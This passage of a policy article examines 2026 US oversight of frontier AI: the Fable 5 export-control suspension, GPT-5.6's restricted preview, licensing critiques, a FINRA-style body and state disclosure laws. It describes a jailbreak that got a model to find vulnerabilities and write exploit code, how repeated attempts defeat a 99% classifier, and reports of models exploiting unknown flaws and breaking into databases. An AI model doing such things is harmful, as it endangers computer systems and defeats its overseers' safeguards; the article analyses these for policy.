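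The order also does not specify what happens if the examiners find something dangerous. It gives them no power to refuse a release, and section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a compulsory regime, because the government will have its own way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The government later stopped a release without using either the threshold or section 3.

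### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic received an order on 12 June to block access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

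The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors to China. This letter was broader than any before it, covering all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a report by Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

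The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop this kind of attack. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government published no analysis that outsiders could compare with it.

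Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Nobody outside the government can judge whether Fable's safeguards were too weak without seeing the evaluation.

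To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

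Anthropic says that the few answers that get past its classifier lack the detail an attacker would need. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and investigate misuse. An examiner would have to test this monitoring as well as the classifier, because the danger depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies considered Fable safe to release but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that one reason was Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, provide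 staff to help with the tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

During those 19 days, the burden of proof was on the developer, as O'Neil wants. But Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies without the kind of explicit, published rule she also wants.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing framework

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies. OpenAI objected to making this process permanent, arguing that it would keep the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems.

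OpenAI published some of its own evidence. It had spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for jailbreaks that work in many situations. In tests on two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. The public does not know what the government tested during the preview or what result it wanted.

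OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) had reported it would. The partners had received access 13 days earlier. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

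The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, so a ban on sharing could remove an experienced examiner. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

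### Why critics call this licensing

Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. The administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access, and affects when the public can use a model. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime.

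The libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it could be worse than an FDA for AI. He opposes an approval agency, but says one created by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and let companies appeal. He also writes that Anthropic claimed officials had assured it that Fable was safe. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions weeks of testing with the government, but no such assurance.

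The administration can reasonably reply that taking part in the order's framework is voluntary and that OpenAI agreed to the limited preview. Export controls are a separate and much older power, meant to keep dangerous technology away from foreign militaries. If officials believed that a model could help Chinese or Russian intelligence, they might have had to wait years for Congress to pass an AI law. The restrictions were also short. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was in preview for 13, while the FDA takes months to review a drug. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

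Kessler's other testimony makes it hard to treat the voluntary review and the export controls as separate. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that any company ignoring the order's pathway now knows that his bureau can restrict its models with the "tools at our disposal".

A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh a certain delay against a possible shutdown. Suppose that cooperating costs 13 days, and that refusing brings a probability p of a 19-day shutdown. Suppose also that a day of shutdown is k times as costly as a day of delay. Cooperating is cheaper if

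p × k × 19 > 13

If a day of shutdown is as bad for the developer as a day of delay (k = 1), the developer should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 68%. A shutdown also interrupts customers who already rely on the model. If that makes each day of shutdown three times as bad as a day of delay, the threshold falls to about 23%. It falls further if the developer fears a longer shutdown, and Anthropic could not know on 12 June that its shutdown would last only 19 days. A government can therefore get most developers to volunteer without threatening them very often.

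Conner worries that a president could use this power against enemies or to help a favoured company. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. This is a reason to suspect retaliation, but does not show that it happened. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. The suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had made its reasons public.

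Some companies may like the arrangement. Another Just Security article points out that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and suggests looking at how the order increases the power of both the White House and the companies. A developer on good terms with officials might gain early customers among the trusted partners and a say when officials write the rules.

### What the review tests

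A government review avoids one weakness of most audits because the developer does not choose the examiners or pay them a fee. But the examiners still need the developer's help. Anthropic has promised them technical staff and a large amount of computing power, which could make them more dependent on the company they are testing.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model, although CAISI might examine it under a separate agreement. The order does not address discrimination. If the recruiter with 400 applications pasted them into a chatbot, the chatbot could rank older applicants lower even if its model had passed every government test. None of the events of 2026 advanced O'Neil's proposal for hiring software.

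The standard is also secret. Some of the test questions need to stay secret, but a secret threshold is harder to justify because a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered. For jailbreaks, Anthropic says that neither developers nor governments have an agreed standard for when to act. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on one that would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

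- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody could find or obtain it

The result will depend on how people combine the scores, which Anthropic's June proposal does not settle. Suppose that a panel scores the Amazon jailbreak from 0 to 1 on each criterion. It might give 0.1 for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things, 0.3 for breadth, and 0.9 for each of the other two, because the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The average is 0.55, which sounds moderately serious, but multiplying the scores gives 0.02, which sounds trivial. Multiplying makes more sense if a jailbreak that gives attackers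 nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

Developers have little chance to appeal. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have sued on constitutional grounds, but it chose to negotiate. Negotiating probably brought Fable back sooner than a lawsuit would have, but it produced no court ruling to guide other developers.

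### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal system on 14 July. He wants a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

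As the Council on Foreign Relations article describes the plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but, once the process had been shown to work, would be required to deploy a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

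The plan would test for more dangers than the June order and could give developers a way to appeal. A brokerage firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Such government supervision may also be legally required. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not exercise that power alone. A body that could keep a model off the American market would face the same objection, and Congress would almost certainly have to authorise it.

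The Council on Foreign Relations article supports the general idea but raises five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Industry funding could compromise the body's independence, as critics say it did with credit ratings before 2008. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but the public members may acquire interests in the industry over time. A frontier AI body would also rely on far fewer companies for funding. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can easily withstand the loss of one. If five developers funded an AI body equally and one left during the voluntary period, the body would lose a fifth of its budget.

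The review body would pose a national security problem because its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for foreign spies. Some of its findings might have to be classified. Without the intelligence agencies' involvement, it might miss dangers that only they could recognise, but the public would learn little from its work if those agencies took too much control of it.

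The review body's legitimacy would be in doubt abroad and at home. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept its safety standards because American companies would pay for it. The American public may not trust it because it would examine only the risks that worry companies and security agencies, and ignore jobs, privacy and inequality. For example, it would not help an applicant who suspects that software rejected her because of her age.

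Government review would be difficult in practice because the law would have to guarantee access to the models, and most of the people who know how to test them work for the companies that build them.

The last problem is measurement. Benchmarks lose their value when every new model gets a nearly perfect score, and test results rarely come with a realistic estimate of their uncertainty. A certificate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Fable's safeguards, for example, changed substantially within three weeks of its release.

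The article's main remedy is to have separate groups, each with its own funding, write the standards, build the testing tools and carry out the evaluations. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, but no industry money would go to writing the standards, so that developers could not buy influence over the definition of "safe". Congress or a charity would have to fund that work instead, and each has its own priorities.

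### Proposals in Congress

Conner wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and let the executive branch restrict one temporarily. The government would have to disclose its reasons and accept court review, whatever law it used, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Conner describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Londoño would limit any new regime to significant risks and points to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as an alternative that Congress is considering.

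Anthropic takes a similar position to Conner on the central point. It said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A developer that has just lost three weeks of business has good reason to want such a process, though large developers could also afford the costs more easily than smaller competitors.

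The demand for clearer rules has some support in both parties. At the July hearing, Democrats complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export control bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. The bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The members disagreed on much else, and their complaints do not show that any particular bill has majority support.

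### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier models that rely mainly on disclosure. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws:

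| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| State permission before release | No | No | No |

These laws require pre-deployment evidence, but they let the developer decide what the evidence must show. In California, a developer breaks the law if it skips tests that it promised in its framework, but a developer that promises little has few commitments to violate. The penalties are also modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover.

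California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers physical harm, stolen models and loss of control, so the jailbreak in the Fable dispute, which exposed a few minor software flaws, probably would not have qualified for an incident report. This seems sensible if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor, but if the government was right, California would not have learned of a serious danger until somebody exploited it.

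*Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule about one kind of jailbreak could be out of date within months, whereas a duty to publish test results would also apply to new dangers. The argument is less persuasive for hiring software, where a rule about selection rates written decades ago would still make sense.

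*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a related case for SB 53. Governments face an evidence dilemma, because acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California trusts developers to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The evidence can inform stricter laws later.

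Checking is the less developed half of California's approach. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. They report that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They also want the state to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. California still has to decide how detailed the published frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover, and how to identify the important incident reports.

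Several contributors to the Carnegie report know the subject firsthand. One now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how few people have the expertise to check frontier developers and how many of them the developers can hire, though they do not discredit the report.
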